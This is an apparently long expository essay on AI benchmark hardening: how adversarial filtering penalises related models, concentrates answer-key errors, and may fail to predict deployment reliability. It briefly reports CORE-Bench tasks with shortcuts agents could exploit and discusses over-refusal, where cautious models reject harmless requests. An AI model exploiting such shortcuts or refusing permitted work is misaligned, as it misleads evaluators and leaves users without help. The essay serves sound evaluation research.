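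Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and filtering with a stronger model generally made them harder still. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%. The effect was smaller on the two commonsense tests, where most models still scored far above chance.

The rankings changed with the choice of filter model, even when Phang and colleagues ignored the cases where a model and its filter shared a base model. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filter models scrambled the order badly. On the commonsense tests, the better models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

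Models also did worse when the model used to filter the items was built on the same base model as they were. Nearly all of them fell in the ranking, typically by several places, and none rose. The few that kept their place were already at the bottom.

One interpretation is that filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models. Another, from Phang and colleagues, is that strong filters leave only items that are hard for every model, so all the models score close to chance and their order is nearly random. On MNLI and SNLI, the models scored between about 35% and 45%, and chance is about 33%. When eighteen models are spread over ten points, adjacent models are only 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items were left, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so many adjacent models would swap places by luck.

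Luck can't easily explain why models rank lower when they share a base model with the filter. A random reshuffle would raise some low-ranked models as well as lower some high-ranked ones, but no model rose when its own base model was used to filter the items.

The models in this study are small by current standards, and each was trained specifically for the task it was tested on. Phang and colleagues also checked ANLI and AdversarialQA and found signs of the same penalty, but they had too few filter models to draw a firm conclusion.

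### Newer tests of filtering

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) suggests that both explanations are partly right. It compares how models rank on all the original MMLU questions with how they rank on the ones kept in MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro dropped the questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly, and four of those eight were versions of Llama 2.

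He began with five of the filter models and 70 models not derived from them, although eight of the 70 came from the same families. Filtering reversed the order of 261 of the 2,775 possible pairs, while random subsets of the same size reversed only 16 to 39. But many of the weaker models were close to guessing on the kept questions. Filtering hardly changed the order of the 35 models that scored at least 30% on those questions, reversing 7 of 595 pairs, which is within the 1 to 8 expected by chance.

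Li then added 79 models that other developers had built from the filter models. This produced 36 reversals too large to attribute to chance, and in every one the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2.

He chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results. MMLU-Pro removed more questions in a later review, and the data can't separate the effect of that review from the effect of the filtering. The models are also older.

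The most direct recent evidence comes from a Ukrainian examination for judges. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) filtered the exam to remove questions that a model could answer from the four options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the options without the question, in eight random orders, and each item that the model got right at least five times was dropped. That left 8,128 of 11,990 items.

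With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20% on the remaining items, below the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.6 scored 52% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49%. The filter had removed the items that Haiku could guess without the question, but stronger models could still guess many of the others.

Ovcharov's figures suggest that filtering moved Haiku from roughly third of 13 models to last. Haiku scores about 40% on the whole examination if its scores on the kept and dropped items are averaged, weighted by the number of items in each group.

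These scores are for guessing without seeing the question. With the question visible, Haiku scored 23 points lower on a sample of kept items than on a sample of dropped ones, and three other models had larger differences. So there is no clear sign that filtering on blind guesses put Haiku at a special disadvantage on the normal test, although the samples had only 400 and 200 items.

Models that tended to pick the same option as Haiku lost more from the filtering, which is some sign of a penalty for similarity. However, the correlation was only 0.58 across the 11 models left after excluding one that answered A to almost everything.

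*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared three outside models with 15 models from the five families used to filter it. The filtering did not visibly lower those families' scores, but they included Claude and GPT models that already had a strong safety record, which could hide a penalty.

### Improvement that comes from selection

Benchmark builders usually remove the items that the best current models get right, then use the remaining items to test later models. The models used for filtering score at or near zero on those items, so almost any later model looks like an improvement.

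Some of this apparent progress would show up even if the model had not changed. Suppose a model always gets 850 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and gets the other 100 right half the time. In the filtering run, it will miss the 50 it always gets wrong and about 50 of the other 100. If the same model then retakes the roughly 100 questions it missed, it will get about 25 right. Its score on them rises from 0% to about 25% because it missed some of them by chance the first time.

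Bartolo and colleagues measured this effect by retraining each of their filter models on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original models had scored 0% exact match on the questions people wrote to fool them. On the test sets, the retrained versions of BiDAF, RoBERTa and BERT scored 12%, 16% and 19%. A new model's score is evidence of progress only if it beats these figures, rather than zero.

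The rerun doesn't remove all of the distortion. On ordinary questions, RoBERTa beat BiDAF by 16.5 points when both were trained on the same standard data. On the questions that people wrote to defeat BiDAF, RoBERTa scored 49% against 12% for the retrained BiDAF, a lead of 37 points. The larger lead may partly reflect a real advantage on harder questions, but some of it probably comes from choosing questions that exploit BiDAF's lasting weaknesses.

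The Ukrainian examination shows a similar pattern. With the question hidden and the same weighting as before, GPT-5.6 leads Haiku by about 21 points on the whole examination and by 31 on the items selected because Haiku failed them. GPT-5.6 is better at guessing from the options, but about a third of its lead on the filtered set comes from the filtering.

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert questions. Its builders rejected questions that leading models could already answer. In the paper of the same name, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) attribute some of those models' non-zero scores to randomness in their answers, and caution that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

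A filtered test can also go out of date quickly because the next models really are much better. According to *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a commonsense test called SWAG fooled most models when it came out, but BERT soon "solved" it.

### Defences and their limits

Evaluators can leave the filter models out of the ranking, and Phang and colleagues advise against using those models to judge how hard a filtered test is. But the filter models are often the leading ones, which buyers most want to compare. Leaving them out also doesn't remove the disadvantage to related models. Models descended from Llama 2 were not used to filter MMLU-Pro, but they still fell relative to other models.

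Using several filter models spreads the penalty among them. Li proved that the penalty can't become an advantage for a filter model, so long as the evaluator scores the same answers that decided which items stayed. For example, if a panel of eight models keeps a question when at most four answer it correctly, one model's answer matters only when exactly four of the other seven are right. The question then stays if the model fails it and is removed otherwise. Compared with giving its place to an outside model, the model's presence on the panel can therefore add only questions it fails and remove only questions it answers correctly, so it can't raise the model's score.

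The penalty shrinks as the panel grows. When Li simulated random panels with archived results from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, being on a panel of eight lowered a model's score by 4.07 points on average. Being on a panel of 96 lowered it by 0.39. On MMLU the penalty fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64. Even a one-point penalty could change the order at the top of a leaderboard where scores are close.

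The panel also has to be varied. When four of the eight models came from one family, that family's other models scored 0.66 points lower than with a more mixed panel, measured relative to similar models from unaffected families. In ANLI's later rounds, writers faced one of several copies of RoBERTa on each attempt, trained from different random starting points. RoBERTa still scored only about 20%, well below chance. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses common to that kind of model, which more copies can't fix.

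A fresh run removes the part of the penalty that comes from bad luck but leaves the part that comes from lasting weaknesses. The evaluator filters on one set of answers, then has every model answer the kept items again and scores only the new answers. In one test, Li filtered BigCodeBench using the panel's answers to detailed instructions, then scored the same models on their answers to shorter ones. The penalty fell from 4.05 points to 1.24, and it shrank to about a third of its original size at other panel sizes too. The second set of answers came from a different prompt format, so this is not quite the same as running the original test twice.

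It is sometimes possible to work back from a hardened test to the original one. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, propose reporting accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. The overall score is then a weighted average:

overall accuracy = sum over difficulty levels of (share of items at that level × accuracy at that level)

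Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If the original benchmark is 80% easy, the model scores 88% on it. If hardening makes 80% of the questions hard, it scores 67%. An evaluator who knows both mixes can recover the 88% from the results on the hardened test.

Reweighting works only if the hard questions in the new test are a random sample of the hard questions in the original. Filtering on one model's failures breaks that condition, most severely for that model, because it removes the hard questions the model answered correctly. Reweighting can't make up for the missing questions, so the evaluator would have to test the model on a random sample of the questions that the filter removed.

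## Wrong labels in hardened sets and what cleaning shows

The defences against unfair filtering all rely on a correct answer key. When the key is wrong, a correct answer can be marked as a failure, and an evaluator who keeps the items that a model fails will keep the mislabelled item.

### How a few faulty items become many

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. A good model fails nearly all of those, say 18, and passes the other two only by giving the same wrong answer as the key. If it answers 96% of the 980 correctly labeled items correctly, it fails about 39 of them. A hardened set that keeps only the model's failures then has about 57 items, of which 18, or about 32%, are mislabeled, compared with 2% of the full benchmark.

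A stronger filter model makes the filtered set dirtier, because it fails fewer sound items but about as many faulty ones.

| Filter model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98 | 18 | 16% |
| 96% | 39 | 18 | 31% |
| 99% | 10 | 18 | 65% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 18 | 95% |

If the evaluator filters with the 99% model, a later model that answers every question correctly will score only about 35% on the filtered set. Errors in the answer key cause the entire shortfall, which could be mistaken for a serious gap in ability. A model could score higher only by repeating the key's errors, perhaps because it had seen the answers in training.

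Keeping only items that several models all fail raises the share of mislabelled items further. Good models tend to give the same correct answer to a mislabelled item, so they are all marked wrong on it, while their errors on sound items overlap less. Suppose a second 96% model fails half of the sound items that the first one failed and 90% of the mislabelled ones. About 20 sound items and 16 mislabelled ones remain, and the mislabelled share rises from 31% to 45%.

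### Wrong labels, ambiguous items and hard items

An item that models fail may have a wrong label, but it may also be ambiguous or simply hard. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, give examples from older benchmarks. One arithmetic problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2. Another describes ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty, so it has no clear answer. A third item is clear and correctly labelled, so the failure on it is real. In it, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

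A wrong label marks correct answers as errors, which can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. An ambiguous question favours models that happen to read it as its author did. An evaluator can correct a wrong label, but has to rewrite an ambiguous question, accept several answers to it or delete it. Questions that are hard but clear and correctly labelled should stay in the set.

Phang and colleagues found that filtering with AFLite tends to keep items whose labels people disagreed on. Five people labelled each item in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets' builders accepted an item only if at least three of them agreed. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less people had agreed on the items that AFLite kept. Agreement was high on the items it removed in its first round, whichever model was used.

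Low agreement doesn't show that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the contested items were ambiguous, mislabelled or hard enough for careless people to get wrong. They suggest collecting more human labels for such items and testing whether models can predict how people's labels split. That would suit ambiguous sentences, but if a question has one right answer, someone has to work it out to check the label.

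### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Experts have done this for many questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which Phan and colleagues screened against leading models. A later account in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers, describes the screening. A short-answer question passed only if every model in a group that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed. Expert reviewers then refined and selected from these, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full.

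Screening on this scale can greatly concentrate errors. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong answer key and the models failed nearly all of those, they would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000 survivors, or 16%. Writers also had an incentive to find questions that models failed, since the best questions earned $500 or $5,000 and any accepted question could bring co-authorship. A writer who had made an honest mistake in the key would see the models fail, just as if the question were hard.

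The organisers had students from leading US universities solve two samples of 200 questions. The students, question writers and organisers passed any disputes back and forth until they reached consensus. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised questions with problems similar to those found. The second round gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4%.

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, published a higher estimate, judging about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. The organisers did their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and put disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The organisers replied that one reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles a question, and that some answers come from a contributor's own experiments and are hard to find in the literature.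 They also said some outside reviewers had looked for support for an open-ended answer when the question asked only for the most plausible option.

Those are fair reasons not to call every disputed answer wrong, but they don't make the disputed questions good test items. If other experts can't confirm an answer, a model's failure to give it is weak evidence of ignorance. Even if only 15.4% of the answers are disputed, a model that knew everything could lose many points, depending on how many of those answers are wrong.

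In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested. Outside experts checked each question, several leading models attempted it, and internal experts made the final decision. The team passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

This doesn't mean that 73% of the exam was wrong, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The team also classed questions as uncertain when it lacked the expertise to settle them, and it attempted repairs only in subjects where experts can check answers objectively, such as mathematics and chemistry.

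The scores better indicate how much of the exam changed in ways that matter. The table covers text-only questions, and "repaired" means the team changed the question or its final answer.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Repaired questions, before | Repaired questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
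| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions. If nothing else changed, the team must have repaired about 26% of the text-only questions.

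After the repairs, every model did better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them and, by the same calculation, about 24% on the rest. We'd expect this if many of the repaired questions had never been especially hard and had passed the screening because of their faults. The gap could also exist because the repair process drew on models' answers, which may have shifted some answer keys towards the answers models tend to give, or because the rest of the exam still contains the uncertain questions.

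The ranking on the whole exam hardly changed. Every pair of models kept its order except Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had been tied. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. The faulty questions had lowered all seven models' scores by similar amounts, so they distorted claims about how far the models were from expert level more than they distorted the ranking. Models with closer scores could still have changed places.

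Deciding whether a label is wrong or a question is ambiguous also takes judgement. One HLE question concerned a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them, and asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because the hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the theory requires. An engineer could defend the original answer, so it would be safer to reword the question to specify the rate in theory or on real hardware than to change the key.

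The organisers have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update regularly, for when models reach the highest score that the original's errors allow.

### Looking for real failures in old tests

An evaluator can also repair a saturated benchmark by correcting its labels instead of hardening it. If a model scores 95% and nobody has checked the answer key, the remaining 5% could all be label errors or include failures that users would encounter.

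Vendrow and colleagues gave several leading models questions from 15 older benchmarks. They inspected a question by hand whenever at least one model disagreed with the answer key. To make a perfect score possible, they corrected wrong labels and removed badly written questions. They call the results platinum benchmarks.

On eight of the 14 text benchmarks, faulty items caused at least three-quarters of the models' apparent failures. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they caused 48%. Models failed an average of 10.1 of the 300 sampled questions before cleaning and 5.2 of the remaining 274 afterwards. The researchers write that GSM8K's error rate is 5%, but their table shows that they removed 26 of the 300 questions and relabelled one, which is 9%.

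Cleaning removed about five failures per model, so the models had matched the key on roughly 22 of the 27 faulty GSM8K questions. Nearly all of those questions were badly written, and a model can often guess what the author meant or remember the published answer. The 1,000-item example assumes that a model fails 18 of 20 faulty items, which is more realistic when the keys are plainly wrong.

Models still made real errors after cleaning. On the 2,752 cleaned text questions, OpenAI's o1 made 13 errors at its high reasoning setting, while GPT-4o mini made 135. The cleaned tests therefore still separated strong models from weak ones, but they separated the leading models less clearly. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 made one error, o1 two and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three, differences small enough that they could easily be chance. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the counts don't describe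 current systems.

The most useful result came from studying individual errors. A handful of them on a saturated test led the researchers to failure modes that were common under particular conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly, got a whole number and then rounded up anyway. In one problem it worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses and answered 738. On similar problems that the researchers generated, the model made this mistake 20% of the time when the correct answer was prime. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first one in over 85% of newly generated questions.

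The method misses a faulty question if every model gives the answer in the key. It can also miss questions that models answer correctly for the wrong reason, since nobody inspects a question that every model passes.

### CORE-Bench after its scores saturated

That second kind of fault was common in CORE-Bench Hard, which tests AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and it can take actions such as running programs. In this benchmark, the agent receives the code and data from a published scientific paper and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

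In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 33.3% and GPT-5 scored 26.7% with CORE-Agent, the scaffold that the benchmark's builders supplied. Later, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code scored close to the maximum after a few manual corrections to the grading.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag suspicious steps in the agents' logs, then checked the flagged tasks by hand. They found 15 faulty tasks, including some with wrong answers in the key and some that no agent could solve. Another 20 tasks had shortcuts, such as a results file that already contained the answer. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

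Unsolvable tasks make agents look worse than they are, while shortcuts make them look better. An evaluator who had hardened CORE-Bench by keeping only the tasks that agents failed would have removed many of the shortcuts but kept the unsolvable tasks, which would then have made up a larger share of the set.

The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. It is still saturated, since the best agent solved all 39 and several others missed only one. GPT-5 scored 84.6% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, compared with 26.7% earlier. The earlier score was evidently a poor measure of what the model could do with a better scaffold, though the tasks had changed too.

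A good score on v1.1 might still depend on its fields, computer science, medicine and social science. Nadgir and colleagues therefore built CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), with 19 tasks mostly from engineering and physics. Twelve agents scored between 84.2% and 100% on it, and the top five were statistically indistinguishable. The change of field didn't expose a large weakness, but each task is worth more than five percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate weakness. The tasks also have the same structure as those in v1.1.

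Other measurements still separated the agents:

- **Cost.** GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.
- **Scaffold.** GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning scored 94.9% with Codex CLI and 51.3% with CORE-Agent.
- **Type of failure.** Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but the two agents got different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. Across the models tested, CORE-Agent more often computed the wrong quantity, while OpenCode more often ran out of time or failed to install software.
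- **Confidence.** Five agents succeeded in 93% of repeated runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

The type of failure matters most for predicting harm. A run that stops without an answer is a nuisance, but a wrong number that looks right may end up in someone's report. Two agents with the same score can therefore pose quite different risks to their users.

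Nadgir and colleagues also measured whether an agent helped people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with 25 sessions using an agent and 25 without. Sessions without one took 2.11 times as long, and five of those sessions hit the three-hour limit. This is closer to deployment than any benchmark score, but it measures time saved. Most of the answers had no verified correct result to compare them with, so the study doesn't show how often the agent's help led to a wrong conclusion. It also tested only one agent, so it can't be used to rank agents.

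### When every system passes every sound item

Cleaning can reveal failures that label errors were hiding, but it can't distinguish between systems that pass every remaining item. Suppose an evaluator removes all 20 faulty items from the 1,000-item benchmark. One system fails one in 1,000 questions of this kind, and another fails one in 10,000. The first has a 38% chance of passing all 980 sound items (0.999⁹⁸⁰), and the second has a 91% chance. Both will often score 100%, even though the first fails ten times as often.

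Small benchmarks can miss even higher failure rates. The agent that solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1 might still fail about one in eleven similar tasks, because the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 91%.

More sound items of the same kind would narrow that range, but they wouldn't cover situations that the benchmark leaves out. Vendrow and colleagues could generate new problems about buses because a model had already made a mistake on an old one. When every system passes every sound item, there are no such mistakes to follow up, and the evaluator has to look for failures elsewhere, such as in records of actual use.

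## When a hardened ranking carries over to deployment

Hardening a benchmark gives some failure modes far more weight than they have in real use. Whether the ranking still holds for users depends on how much those weights change and how the systems differ within each failure mode.

### A failure rate as a weighted sum

Suppose each request to a system belongs to one of several groups, each with its own failure mode. Let pₖ be group k's share of requests in deployment, and let fₖ be the share of those requests that the system gets wrong. Then:

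failure rate in deployment = sum over all modes of pₖ × fₖ

The failure rate on a hardened test is the same sum with other shares, qₖ:

failure rate on the hardened test = sum over all modes of qₖ × fₖ

If system A fails no more often than system B in every mode, A can't rank below B, whatever share of cases each mode makes up. If each system fails less often than the other in some modes, the ranking depends on those shares. It then carries over from the test to deployment only if the change in shares doesn't outweigh the differences in the systems' failure rates.

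In the example below, messy inputs might be mistyped questions, and contrived inputs might be questions with every word spelled backwards.

| Kind of input | Share in deployment | Share in hardened set | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Messy | 4% | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| Contrived | 1% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

In deployment, A fails 0.94% of requests (0.95 × 0.4% + 0.04 × 4% + 0.01 × 40%) and B fails 1.39%. But on the hardened set, A fails 32.8% and B fails 17.2%. A buyer who chose B based on the hardened set would get 48% more failures in deployment than with A.

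In this example, the hardened items are labeled correctly, no filter model distorts their selection, and A really is worse at contrived inputs. Claude Opus 4.6 resembles A in this last respect, since it refused most of Golikov and colleagues' scrambled problems.

A would have ranked first on a hardened set of only messy inputs, with a failure rate of 4% compared with B's 6%. If the evaluator adds contrived inputs, A stays ahead only if messy ones make up more than about 91% of the set. In deployment, B would become the more reliable system if contrived inputs rose from 1% of requests to a little over 3%.

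The example also shows why contrived inputs are tempting. The two systems differ by 20 points on them, so the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors with about 40 inputs. On ordinary inputs they differ by 0.6 points, and reaching the same threshold takes about 1,500 inputs. Hardening lets evaluators detect a difference between systems with fewer inputs, but it may not be the difference that users notice.

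An evaluator who reports a separate failure rate for each kind of input can weight each rate by that kind's share of deployment requests. That wouldn't be enough here, because the hardened set contains no ordinary inputs, which account for 95 of B's 139 failures per 10,000 requests.

The formula also assumes that fₖ is the same in the test and in use. Adversarial filtering breaks this assumption for the filter model, which fails the selected items far more often than other items of the same kind. Training can break it in the opposite direction, as it did when Ivanov and Volkov fine-tuned on paired questions. Schmon argues more generally in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark supports a claim about ability only for the systems it was validated on, because the same score can mean different things for systems with different training histories.

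### Weighting failures by harm

A failure rate counts a poor film recommendation and a wrong drug dose as one failure each. To compare harm instead, multiply each term by hₖ, the average harm of a failure in that mode:

expected harm per request = sum over all modes of pₖ × fₖ × hₖ

In 10,000 requests, A fails on 38 ordinary, 16 messy and 40 contrived inputs, and B fails on 95, 24 and 20. If a failure on a contrived input does ten times as much harm as any other failure, A's total harm is 454 units and B's is 319, so B is the safer choice. B is safer whenever that multiple is above 3.25, and A is safer when it is below.

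The less harmful system therefore scores higher on the hardened test, but only by luck, since nobody chose the test's 80% share to reflect harm. To rank systems by harm, an evaluator would set each share in proportion to pₖ × hₖ. The test would then have about 87% ordinary inputs, 4% messy ones and 9% contrived ones, which is much closer to ordinary use than the hardened set.

Buyers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Senior SWE-Bench, a set of software tasks, has two scoring rules. The "tasteful" solve rate considers a judge's view of the code and the design preferences in each task's rubric, while the basic solve rate ignores both. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports that GPT-5.5 has the higher basic solve rate (56.8%, against 46.5% for Fable 5) but the lower tasteful one (15.9%, against 29.1%). A company that will maintain the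 code for years has reason to prefer Fable 5, while someone who needs a script for one afternoon may do better with GPT-5.5.

### How general capability can look like predictive validity

If models with better scores on a hardened benchmark also fail less in deployment, this may only be because they are better at nearly everything. Almost any two tests will rank models in a similar order if the models range from weak to strong.

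Three of Anthropic's models rank in the same order on two tests of different abilities, according to a table of published scores from R&D World (2026). Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 scored 95.5%, 93.9% and 88.6% on the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and 59.0%, 56.8% and 49.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The shared order doesn't make a software repair test a suitable way to find out how much a model knows about classics or chemistry.

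A hardened test is useful if it adds information beyond general capability. One way to check is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures agree after removing what a third measure explains. Let H be the hardened score, D reliability in deployment and G a measure of general capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index:

partial correlation of H and D = (r_HD − r_HG × r_DG) / √[(1 − r_HG²)(1 − r_DG²)]

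Here r_HD is the ordinary correlation between H and D, and likewise for the other pairs. If H correlates with G at 0.9 and D correlates with G at 0.8, then H and D should correlate at 0.72 through general capability alone. An observed correlation of 0.75 is barely higher than that, so the partial correlation is only 0.11. If the observed correlation were 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.50, and the hardened test would give the buyer information beyond general capability.

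Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software engineering. Benchmarks vary in how many such differences they can show, and *BenchScope* (2026) estimates this from models' results on individual items. It finds about 1.5 independent signals in BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, compared with 7.9 in SWE-bench and 28.9 in BigCodeBench. These numbers depend on the sample, and BigCodeBench's fell to 19.7 when the researchers cut the benchmarks to a common size, though the order of the benchmarks stayed the same. A ranking based on 1.5 signals can't reflect much besides one general trait, but even a benchmark with many signals may not measure anything related to the failures users encounter.

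### Correlations over a few systems

Deployment data usually cover few systems, and two rankings of a few systems can agree by chance. Five systems can be ranked in 120 orders. One of these matches the deployment ranking exactly, and four more differ from it by one swap of neighbours. A test with no connection to deployment would therefore reach a Kendall's tau of 0.8 or more about 4% of the time. With three systems, it would match the deployment ranking perfectly one time in six.

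Larger samples narrow the uncertainty slowly. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94 across eight systems, and from 0.52 to 0.82 across 50. Both intervals assume the systems are independent, but several versions of one model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

Using too few tasks causes a similar problem. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Fable 5.1 comes first with 38.8% on private company code. Specific Labs ran 640 attempts across eight combinations of model and software, an average of 80 each, but used only ten tasks. If success depends mainly on which task an agent gets, the standard error of that 38.8% could be as large as 15 points, and more attempts at the same tasks would barely reduce it.

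### Fifty-six benchmarks and what they measure

Most hardened tests have a label, such as "reasoning" or "bias", and buyers use it to guess which failures a test will predict. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked such labels with 53 models from 31 families. They grouped 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety, by the concept each was built to measure, according to its builders. If the labels are informative, tests of the same concept should rank models alike, and tests of different concepts should agree less.

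They excluded four benchmarks as saturated because the best model outscored the middle-ranked model by less than 5% of the possible range. They dropped four more because three models ranked in a different order than in HELM, an earlier large-scale evaluation. The remaining 48 benchmarks gave three main results.

Many correlations between scores on safety tests with the same label, such as refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, were near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the tests were badly built, since a word like "bias" can cover several things. But a buyer can't assume that a model with a good score on one bias test will do well on another, let alone in deployment.

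Capability tests had the opposite problem, as reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with each other. Only summarisation tests were distinct from the rest. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to individual answers, giving each AI model one ability level for a pair of benchmarks, and compared its predictions with those of a version that allows a separate level for each benchmark. For pairs of capability tests, separate levels improved the accuracy measure by only about 0.012 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was 0.062 for pairs of one refusal test and one over-refusal test (which measures whether models reject harmless requests).

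The study's clearest trade-off between failure modes was between refusal and over-refusal. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal. Hardening only the refusal test could therefore move the most cautious models to the top of the ranking, even though their users, who mostly send harmless requests, would get more needless refusals.

The format of a test also mattered, in some analyses more than its subject. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into multiple choice, free answers with an exact key, and free answers graded by a language model, and found that sharing a format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. So if a benchmark and its hardened version are both multiple choice, some of the agreement between their rankings may come from a format that users' questions rarely have.

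Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, also partly reflects reasoning ability, so labeling it only as a bias score can mislead. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Recent commercial model releases often report no other bias test. Making BBQ's passages more intricate would lower scores, but it would probably make the benchmark even more of a reasoning test.

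The study compares tests only with other tests, so it can't show which of them predict failures in use. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't remove general capability from the correlations, which may be why the capability labels looked interchangeable. The HELM check used only three models. However, the main findings held separately for models from before and after October 2024, so they don't depend on one generation.

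### What happened on two successor benchmarks

A benchmark's successor can also show whether a ranking carries over. Paul predicts that the ranking will hold on variants that keep a task's structure, such as paraphrases, but that scores will collapse when the structure changes. He cites the drop from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, to 0.37% on its successor. The successor does change the structure. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based environments, all solvable by people, in which an agent gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves.

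ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, about five months after the paper. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Fable 5.2 97.72%. The earlier 0.37% was fair evidence that success on the older puzzles didn't yet extend to interactive ones, but the leading models now succeed on both.

Some of the shortfall also came from the harness, the software that runs a model through the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6's gains when the harness kept the model's reasoning between steps and condensed long conversations. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that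 GPT-6.2's 100% also required the harness that preserves reasoning. Buyers need the score from the setup their own product will use.

The early ARC-AGI-3 scores were too low to rank models reliably. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

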